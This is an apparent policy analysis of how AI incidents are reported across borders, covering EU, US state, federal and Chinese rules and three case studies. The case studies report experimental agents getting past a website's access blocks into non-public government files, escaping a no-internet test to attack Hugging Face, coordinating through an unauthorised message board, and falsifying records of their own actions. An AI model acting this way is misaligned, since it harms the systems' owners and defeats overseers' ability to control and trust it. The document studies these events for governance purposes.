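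Information about near misses mostly stays with the company. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* explains that the Code defines a near miss but leaves the provider to judge whether it has materially undermined the case for the model's safety. Even if the near miss has done so, the AI Office is likely to learn of it first from a revised safety document, because the Code does not treat it as a reportable incident.

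### California and New York

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian statute in an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage
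- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception of the developer by a model that raises catastrophic risk, even without harm

The developer would not have to report the attack on the hospital if nobody was hurt, because the damage is far below a billion dollars. If a patient received a wrong dose and fell ill, the developer would have to decide whether an agent using a password it found counts as loss of control. The statute does not define loss of control, and neither does the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final version of the RAISE Act.

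Both states require a report within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require harm, which limits how much the rule can help B. If the agent has changed medication settings but no patient has yet taken the wrong medicine, the developer probably owes no urgent report, although this is when a warning would be most useful.

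*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's ordinary deadline of 72 hours a marked departure from California's 15 days. New York's reporting period also starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished.

Only companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations have these duties. A firm in California that rents such a model and runs the agent does not have to report to the state under SB 53, even though it has the best records of what the agent did. Both laws cover models that a developer uses only internally, while the EU's rules mostly do not. California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months.

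The penalties are modest. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that an earlier version of the bill allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million. The fines apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A developer that worries more about its reputation than about the fine may still choose not to report an incident.

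### Washington

No federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the US government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a 2026 commentary by Lee and Hedlin on warnings between the United States and China. Two bills that would change this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. More general rules happen to cover some incidents. A publicly traded company, for example, must disclose a cyberattack on its own systems within four business days of judging it material to investors, but that rule would not cover an attack by its product on a foreign hospital.

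The White House has relied on voluntary promises instead. Under its accord on superintelligence, companies promise to find and fix safety problems, but Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord sets no deadline and doesn't require companies to notify a regulator. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents to the government. It is not a regulator, so its recommendations would become binding only if someone with the power to issue binding rules adopted them.

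The federal government also has few people to read the reports. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, by Lee and Hedlin's figures, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released only one.

This leaves the state laws, which the White House has tried to restrain. IAPP describes an executive order that threatens states with Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The order cannot repeal a state law, but a successful lawsuit could remove the only American duties that specifically cover frontier incidents before Congress replaces them.

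A federal reporting duty would probably be more useful to B than a state one, because the federal government conducts the country's diplomacy. California and New York have both prepared for a federal duty. Each may accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule in place of its own, and New York would then require copies of the federal reports.

### China

China's deadlines are the shortest of the five, but they come from rules about networks. Measures in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a large cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators four hours. An incident counts as large if, for example, it exposes the personal data of a million people or causes direct losses of five million yuan. The rules apply to anyone who runs a network or provides services over one in China. They do not clearly cover an attack by a Chinese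 company's AI agent on a hospital abroad, because the damage occurs on a network that someone else runs in another country.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require a provider that discovers a user breaking the law with its service to restrict or stop the service, keep records and report to the authorities. This would cover a customer who sent the agent into the hospital on purpose, at least if the company offered the service to the public in mainland China. It would not obviously cover an agent that went there by itself. The rules set no deadline in hours for the report.

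Lee and Hedlin report that the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, recently began to demand more from AI developers, including safety tests and protection against loss of control. They see a weakness in how oversight is divided. Several ministries and commissions share responsibility for AI, some agencies lack technical staff, and many of the most experienced specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's logs. Their account comes from a short newspaper piece arguing for reform, so it is an outline and not a legal survey. If it is right, Chinese officials could compel a developer to answer questions but might struggle to understand the answers, whereas US federal officials have no specific law for compelling answers.

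### What officials may tell another country

Suppose an official in A has received the report and wants to warn B. The EU has the clearest rule. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it does not stop them from issuing warnings. It also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. B would need to have made this arrangement before the incident. Without one, its health ministry could receive a warning but probably not the logs.

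California's SB 53 allows the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to the state's legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The list includes no foreign authority. Before sharing a report, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. SB 53 also exempts the reports from California's public records law, so a foreign journalist or hospital cannot obtain them through a records request. That exemption does not itself forbid an official from calling B, but a cautious lawyer would treat the list as complete and send the report to the federal government, where no AI law determines what happens to it.

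New York's wording is looser. Its office may pass reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and it may consider the need to coordinate with other agencies "or other entities". The act does not define these terms, so B's health ministry might qualify. But the drafters seem to have had American bodies in mind, because the next provision exempts forwarded reports from New York's own disclosure law, which does not bind a foreign ministry. The US Constitution would not clearly prevent New York from sharing a report abroad, since it restricts agreements between US states and foreign powers, and a telephone call about a faulty agent is not an agreement.

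Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold these reports. The forms in both states cover the date, why the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. An official could read all of that to B without revealing how the developer trained the model. But it would answer few of the hospital's urgent questions, because neither form expressly covers the model's name, whether it is still running, or which countries it has reached.

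From January 2027 California must also publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York must do so from 2028. Both summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so B could learn from them that agents sometimes break into hospitals, but not which agent broke into its own hospital.

In China the firmest limits apply to companies and researchers. Rules issued in 2021 require the maker of a network product to report a security flaw to the industry ministry within two days, and forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the agent had exploited such a flaw, a Chinese researcher who understood the attack could tell the software's foreign maker but not the hospital. The Data Security Law, passed the same year, requires anyone to get official approval before handing data stored in China to foreign police or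 courts. Neither rule prevents the Chinese government from warning B, but together they leave that decision to the government alone.

A 1986 American statute generally bars communications and storage providers from giving a foreign government the contents of customers' messages, except through a treaty procedure or under a special agreement. It is unsettled how far the statute applies to conversations with an AI system. The statute protects privacy, but it may affect B's request for logs in much the same way as the Chinese law.

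### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The mapping study examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, and broke a reporting duty down into a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. It found 27 operative provisions that require or recommend some kind of report on serious incidents. Nineteen state no consequence, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are EU provisions, and the third requires Brazilian courts to report problems with generative AI within 72 hours.

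Outside the EU, the study found no binding duty in force that requires the provider of a model to report a serious incident. Eight jurisdictions had no provision of any kind:

- Canada, Chile and Peru
- Nigeria and South Africa
- Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates

France and Germany had no reporting requirements of their own and relied on EU law. Canada has a public body that evaluates AI models, and the United Arab Emirates has a capable financial supervisor. Both countries could therefore handle reports, but neither requires anyone to send them.

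Where reporting duties exist, governments have often added them to older systems. Indian guidelines list attacks that use AI among the events that organisations must report to the national cybersecurity team within six hours. South Korean guidance calls for financial companies to report immediately when an AI incident threatens to spread through the financial system, even if it has not happened yet. Extending an older system is quicker than building a new one, but reporting still depends on the kinds of events the older system was designed to cover. An AI failure that leaks no data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may fall under none of these duties, however much harm it does.

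Penalties are sometimes left out on purpose. India's guidelines separate its planned incident database from punishment, and a committee on AI in Indian finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" so that firms would report incidents. Aviation investigators work on a similar principle.

The study also found that every duty concerns one organisation and its own products. If the same model caused small failures at hospitals in five countries, through five operators, each operator might report its own case or decide that it was too minor to report. None of the provisions makes anyone responsible for connecting the five cases.

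These figures come from a working paper and can overstate what companies must report. The study counts provisions, which gives a sentence in official guidance the same weight as a statute, and some of the 27 are in bills that no parliament has passed. It also counts Article 73 as in force, which is formally correct but of little use until the postponed rules take effect. Because the study covers only rules about general-purpose AI, companies may have other duties where it found none. A Canadian hospital that lost patient records, for example, would still have duties under privacy law, but it would report a data breach and might never learn that an AI agent had caused it.

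### When the law waits for harm

Even a complete duty is useless if its trigger misses the event. Gomez and colleagues tested this with ten incidents and the eight criteria they had developed for international escalation. An assessor goes through the criteria in order, like a flowchart:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for instance because it is military?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the case escalates at once, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
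4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

For each case, the team asked whether the criteria would have raised an alarm, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. Five incidents escalated, two led to an alert and three dropped out.

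A state-backed espionage campaign that used an AI coding tool was escalated immediately. One of the two alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers had reached an exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens in less than three minutes. Little harm had followed, but an attacker could have done a great deal of harm with the tokens. The discarded cases included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. They also included OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria require AI to have caused the harm, and here it had only given the company a chance to notice the danger, though a government might well have wanted that warning.

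Under these criteria, the hospital in B would probably get an alert, because the incident crossed a border but caused no severe harm. If the assessor decided that the developer had lost control of the agent, the incident would escalate at once.

If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may know on the first day, but neither the EU's definition nor SB 53 requires a report until harm follows. The harm may come months later in another country, where nobody may connect it to the theft. Gomez and colleagues would drop the requirement of harm where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. The theft of weights could easily meet all three conditions. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to this approach by setting a five-day limit for reporting such thefts, but it applies only to companies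 that have signed it.

High thresholds can also leave harmful incidents unreported. Gomez and colleagues imagine a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet falls far below California's reporting threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. EU rules for banks use lower and more varied thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, disruption in two member states or losses above €100,000. They also require banks to add up incidents with the same cause, which the AI laws do not.

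The test supports the argument about triggers better than it supports the eight criteria. The team designed the criteria, chose the incidents and made the judgements, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided some cases differently. They had no independent list of incidents that should have been escalated, so "five out of ten" does not measure accuracy. Two of the five partly concern the same Russian disinformation network. The team says two others, about sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, passed the severity test as groups of cases, but neither reached the required level in any single category of harm on the paper's own scale. The test also cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would produce among thousands of ordinary reports. It does not independently corroborate the mapping study either, because the two papers share two authors.

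### Which gaps come from sovereignty

Most of these gaps would remain even if every government welcomed questions from abroad. Congress would still have passed no reporting law, half of the twenty jurisdictions would still have no reporting duty of their own, and the EU's high-risk rules would still not start until December 2027. California would still require a report of stolen weights only after an injury. These are failures of domestic law, and they keep A's own government uninformed even before B is involved.

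Weak capacity would also remain a problem. It is a bigger factor in China, if Lee and Hedlin are right about the shortage of technical staff, and in small ministries that could not assess a report at night. Washington lacks money as well as the necessary law.

Commercial secrecy would also hinder sharing. California's instruction to weigh trade secrets before sharing a report will make officials careful, and the EU's confidentiality rules will slow the exchange of technical evidence.

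The Chinese controls on unpublished flaws and on data for foreign police are the clearest cases of sovereignty in the chain, because they reserve to the state a decision that a company or researcher could otherwise make. California's law also includes national security as a reason for caution. It is harder to tell why California's list omits foreign authorities. The legislature may not have thought about hospitals abroad when writing rules for the state's own emergency office, and American states usually leave foreign relations to the federal government.

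None of the five duties in the table prohibits warnings to another government on the ground that AI incidents are an internal affair. None requires a government to warn a country outside its own system, so officials in A decide whether to send such a warning, and we cannot tell from the statutes whether non-interference would influence them.

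## What happened when AI incidents crossed borders in 2025 and 2026

Reporting laws set out who should tell whom, so we need real incidents to learn who kept quiet and why. Three incidents in 2025 and 2026 became public in enough detail to trace the information from the people who first had it to those who needed it. The best documented is a breach in Australia that resembles the attack on the hospital in state B, although no patient's medicine depended on the system involved.

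### An agent in the Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme Medicare, had a website where researchers could look up statistics on health spending. In June 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to a company statement that IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes. The model was supposed to use published figures. When the website blocked some of its requests, the model gained access without permission, opened non-public files and wrote its own files to the server.

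Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled the messages in parliament in November. Services Australia reported the breach to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian.

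| Australian time | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent opens non-public files | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security staff record the breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | OpenAI, since nobody has read the email |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check | The security team at Services Australia |
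| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness and reports it | ASD |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government | The Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 22 September | Services Australia asks for details, and OpenAI briefs officials | Officials who now understand what the agent did |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

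Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, the US date when the agent got in, and Bot Mutiny counts 84 days from then to the email of 10 September. By the Australian dates in the table, the gap was 83 days. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know about the breach either. It found the activity only when it reviewed old test runs, after its agents attacked another company in July. For at least the last 29 days, it knew about the breach but had not told Services Australia.

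The 54 days passed because the breach was detected late, though OpenAI could have watched its experiments more closely. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes the company's assurance that its current monitoring would have noticed the agent and alerted staff. Australia's own monitoring missed the breach, so Australia could not have requested information about it. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

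The 29-day delay was OpenAI's choice. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted "to understand more of the facts" before contacting anyone. When asked why it had not gone to ministers, he replied that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon was apologising to parliament and had reason to present the delay as an excess of care, but the email fits his account. OpenAI sent it to an address for security reports, described the weakness and offered a briefing.

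The notice was unreliable even after a month of checking. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI's statement of 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Services Australia would have been better off with a rough warning in August and corrections later, which is how the convention on nuclear accidents works. Kwon now accepts this, and told the hearing that it is better to inform "even with partial information".

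Some of the delay occurred in Canberra. The email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia then took until 22 September to ask for the details that OpenAI had offered on 10 September. Its staff spent part of that time confirming that the weakness was real. Gallagher said that until the technical briefing, the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

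Even after the briefing, ministers lacked some of the facts. OpenAI's agents had also used the websites of Australia's national health statistics institute, Victoria's health department and New South Wales's crime statistics bureau. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles first described these contacts as apparently "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that the crime bureau's system had also returned internal settings and logs, and that it was unclear whether some of the Victorian data should have been accessible.

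OpenAI probably had no legal duty to write to Australia. California's law is unlikely to cover a breach that injured nobody, and in October the Australian government was still considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents. Kwon said the company had been trying to find "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". Under that standard, it decided that the activity at the national institute did not call for disclosure, because it "seemed consistent with public access". A government might have decided otherwise, since OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had tried and failed to get round the institute's access controls.

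A later incident suggests that the speed of notification depended largely on the company. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, because it now monitored its tests in real time. No new law had taken effect between the two incidents. But the company was facing public anger and a parliamentary inquiry at the time, and it may be slower to notify governments when it is under less scrutiny.

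### What Washington knew and what Canberra asked for

It is unclear whether the US government knew of the Medicare breach before Australia did. In Information Age's timeline of the first days, OpenAI warned Services Australia without going through any American official.

OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with American government sites in unexpected ways, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that the agents had collected publicly available information from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. By 25 September, OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities.

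If American agencies received such notices before Australia did, they had a reason to warn allies that OpenAI's agents were straying onto government websites. According to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026), Albanese did not know of the dozens of other cases when he announced the Medicare breach. The US government had therefore probably not told him about them, but this does not show that it knew.

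On 9 September US Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand details of the July attack and of "other incidents of AI models going rogue", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI emailed Services Australia the same day, American time. This does not prove that the letter prompted the email, but the letter does suggest that Congress also lacked information.

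Albanese directed his public complaint at OpenAI. He called Altman while both were in New York for the UN General Assembly, and afterwards told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" and that an email to a generic address was unacceptable. Marles had met Altman earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew of it at the time.

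Criticising a company is diplomatically easier than criticising its government. Australia could complain about the company in public without accusing Washington of anything, so the dispute never tested whether the United States would regard such an accusation as interference. Australia's government also had a commercial reason to be careful, because it wants American AI companies to invest in the country, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes.

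Since then, Australia has demanded that OpenAI give notice earlier and to the right people. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a task force is reviewing how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents and whether the agent's intrusion broke Australian law. The government is also preparing AI safety legislation for 2027. Australia joined more than 20 countries in calling for global AI standards and human control. In his own speech at the UN, President Trump attacked calls to slow down AI.

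OpenAI has told the Australian parliament that it would welcome mandatory reporting. Such a law would probably shorten a delay like the 29 days, because a company could no longer decide when it knew enough to report. It would do less to shorten a delay like the 54 days, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. It would also be hard to enforce against a developer with no staff or customers in Australia. OpenAI has an interest in good relations with the country, yet Altman declined to appear at the hearing and sent Kwon instead.

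### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an American company, runs a website where researchers around the world share AI models and data. Intruders broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and it disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test during which they should not have been able to reach the internet. OpenAI publicly confirmed its role on 21 July.

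Smalley and Greig write that OpenAI "waited" those five days. According to the company's dates, it didn't know for four of them that it was responsible, so the delay would mostly be due to late detection. The victim noticed the attack before the operator did. Technicians at the hospital in B could likewise see the damage while the company in A still believes its agent is working normally.

Outsiders have not been able to confirm OpenAI's dates. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent assessment. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI. They found that more than 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. But the researchers did not determine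 when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour. They mainly examined 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using such boards since May.

Hawley argues that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. If he is right, the company took a serious risk, but it could have known that the agents were breaking test rules without knowing that they were inside another company's servers. OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face only if it had known about the intrusion or had stopped to find out.

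The assessment is also a rare example of the access to company premises that Ezell and colleagues propose for severe incidents. Hawley complained that the researchers could not query the unreleased model behind 95 per cent of the agents' attack activity. He also wrote that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports. Even complete logs would have needed checking, because agents had falsified some records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A foreign health ministry could expect to see less than these American researchers, who were invited into the building.

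OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so no foreign government had to be told before the victim could learn who had attacked it. Sovereignty therefore cannot explain why the attacker was identified late.

Governments elsewhere heard about the attack from the news. ASD responded publicly by urging care with AI agents, as GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reported on 27 July. An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal more than five weeks earlier, but apparently neither ASD nor OpenAI knew. ASD was free to ask OpenAI whether its agents had accessed Australian systems, but it is unclear whether it did. By OpenAI's account, the company could not have answered correctly until August.

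### A warning that was also an accusation

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's programming tool to spy on about thirty organisations in several countries. The targets of the group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The report accused a foreign state, whereas in the Australian and Hugging Face cases a company admitted to something its own agents had done.

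Anthropic first noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It published its report on 13 November. The victims it had identified therefore heard before the public did, which is the right order if the aim is to limit harm. But the report named neither the victims nor the authorities, so outsiders cannot tell whether a foreign government agency among the victims learned of the attack from Anthropic, the US government or the newspapers.

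If Anthropic is right, the incident had two origin states, because the developer was in the United States and the people directing the system worked for China. A call to the Chinese government could not have worked like the call from A to B in the hospital case, because Anthropic suspected that government of being behind the operation. The developer had to warn the victims directly, and could do so without China's help.

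A spokesman for China's foreign ministry, asked about the report, said that he was not familiar with it and that China opposes hacking. He rejected the charge on the facts and did not claim that the activities of Chinese hackers were an internal affair, which would have been hard to argue about operations against organisations in other countries. China's initiative on AI governance opposes using AI to interfere in other states' affairs, so appealing openly to non-interference would have drawn attention to a principle that the alleged campaign broke.

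China regularly responds to such accusations by asking for evidence, and in this case the request had some merit. Several security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that would let others recognise the attackers or check the attribution. The UN experts' norm that accusations should be substantiated applies only to states, but the reasoning behind it applies equally to companies. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a full account would expose the victims or help the group avoid detection next time. It also had a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful and its security team as alert, which is a reason to want outside confirmation.

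A victim can use a list of compromised accounts and machines to protect itself even if it doubts that China was involved. If governments sent warnings separately from attributions, the recipient could act on a warning without endorsing the attribution, and the accused state would have less to object to. Separating the two is difficult once a company has published them together.

### What held the information back

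| Possible cause | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Espionage with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late detection | Strong support: up to 54 days | Strong support, if OpenAI's dates are right | Unclear, because the start of the campaign is uncertain |
| Company choice | Strong support: at least 29 days | Disputed | Likely for the timing of publication; victims heard earlier |
| No legal duty | Likely contributed, since OpenAI set its own standard | Unclear | Possible; California's reporting law was not yet in force |
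| Government secrecy | No evidence that it delayed the warning to Australia | No evidence | Unclear, because Anthropic did not say which authorities it contacted |
| Appeal to non-interference | No evidence | Could not explain a delay between two American companies | Absent from the Chinese spokesman's reply |

The lack of a legal duty is the hardest cause to assess, because its effect depends on how the company would have responded to one. If a law had required it, OpenAI might have written to Australia in August, or it might have argued that it had not yet established what happened. Kwon's statement that a mandatory framework would create "clear expectations" supports the first possibility, but an executive would be expected to say this to legislators considering such a law.

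Government secrecy played a small part after the warning arrived. Services Australia read the email on 11 September, but the public heard nothing until the 24th. The tabled messages show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The government spent part of that time checking the facts, and OpenAI gave the same reason for its own silence. It is unclear whether the Australian government warned other governments during those two weeks, when similar agents might have reached their websites.

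In the accounts of these cases, no official withheld a warning, or refrained from asking for one, out of respect for non-interference. Services Australia was slow to contact OpenAI because it was testing whether the weakness existed, and nothing suggests it doubted its right to ask. This evidence is only moderately good, because the documents from Australia cover its government's correspondence with OpenAI and would probably not mention a decision by US officials to leave the matter to the company.

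The three cases were unusually well publicised, so they cannot show how often any of these causes operates. A warning that worked quickly and quietly would rarely make the news, and neither would an incident that a government or company concealed. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had compromised at least three organisations but did not name them, so outsiders cannot check whether any warning had to cross a border.

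OpenAI holds much better evidence. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it was still searching about 50 petabytes of records, spending more than $500,000 a day. If it published the dates of each intrusion, discovery and notice, along with the affected organisation's country, researchers could test whether foreign victims waited longer to be notified than American ones.

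## The incident channel between the United States and China

The breach of the Medicare portal involved an American company and a close American ally. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is a harder test of whether governments can warn each other. Both countries reject outside control of their AI, and each accuses the other of spying. Their agreement suggests that non-interference does not make it impossible to share information on AI incidents. But agreeing to a channel is much easier than sending a warning, and by late November neither government appeared to have confirmed that the channel was working.

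### Two statements, one day apart

The agreement grew partly out of trade diplomacy. After President Trump visited President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Officials held a first AI dialogue in September during the eighth round of trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* reports. Xi then came to Washington. The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

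| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel, which both agreed "to establish" | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

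Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry kept writing "AI". Both governments seem to mean the same technology. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to keep quiet about a faulty software agent could claim that no superintelligence was involved.

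The dates also differ slightly, since an exchange in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. The White House wrote as if the dialogue already existed, but neither government claimed that the channel did.

The two sentences on the channel match except for the name of the technology, and they specify little. Neither contains the words "notify" or "warn", so a government could also use the channel to make or deny an accusation. Neither defines an incident. Earlier talks had concerned incidents that reach the level of national security, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), but neither sentence includes that threshold. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what the two sides would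 tell each other.

There is also no deadline, not even the vague "forthwith" of the convention on nuclear accidents, and no promise to answer questions or correct a first report. Neither sentence names an office. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of an earlier AI dialogue between the two countries in 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 Bessent took the lead, and China's commerce ministry reported on the first session. The officials who know each other best are therefore trade negotiators, who are not the obvious people to read a hospital's server logs in an emergency.

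### What had happened by late November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two governments had begun their work "by establishing a new dialogue". They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives much the same account. A promise of such warnings would be a real advance on the September wording. However, this was Bessent's description, and China had not agreed to it in any published text.

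Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and in his opening remarks Trump raised farm exports, Iran's nuclear programme and energy supplies through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States had not yet published an account of the meeting when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. China's account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the pledge doesn't settle who would answer a call through the incident channel.

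The promised November exchange took place if it meant the leaders' own meeting, which is how The Korea Times had understood the phrase. Bessent had expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be hard for two presidents to do in an hour, but there is no public sign of a separate session of officials or technical experts. Neither government seems to have announced a contact point, a test message or a starting date for the channel. They were most likely still setting it up.

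### Human control of military decisions

Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi in more general terms, as wanting to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

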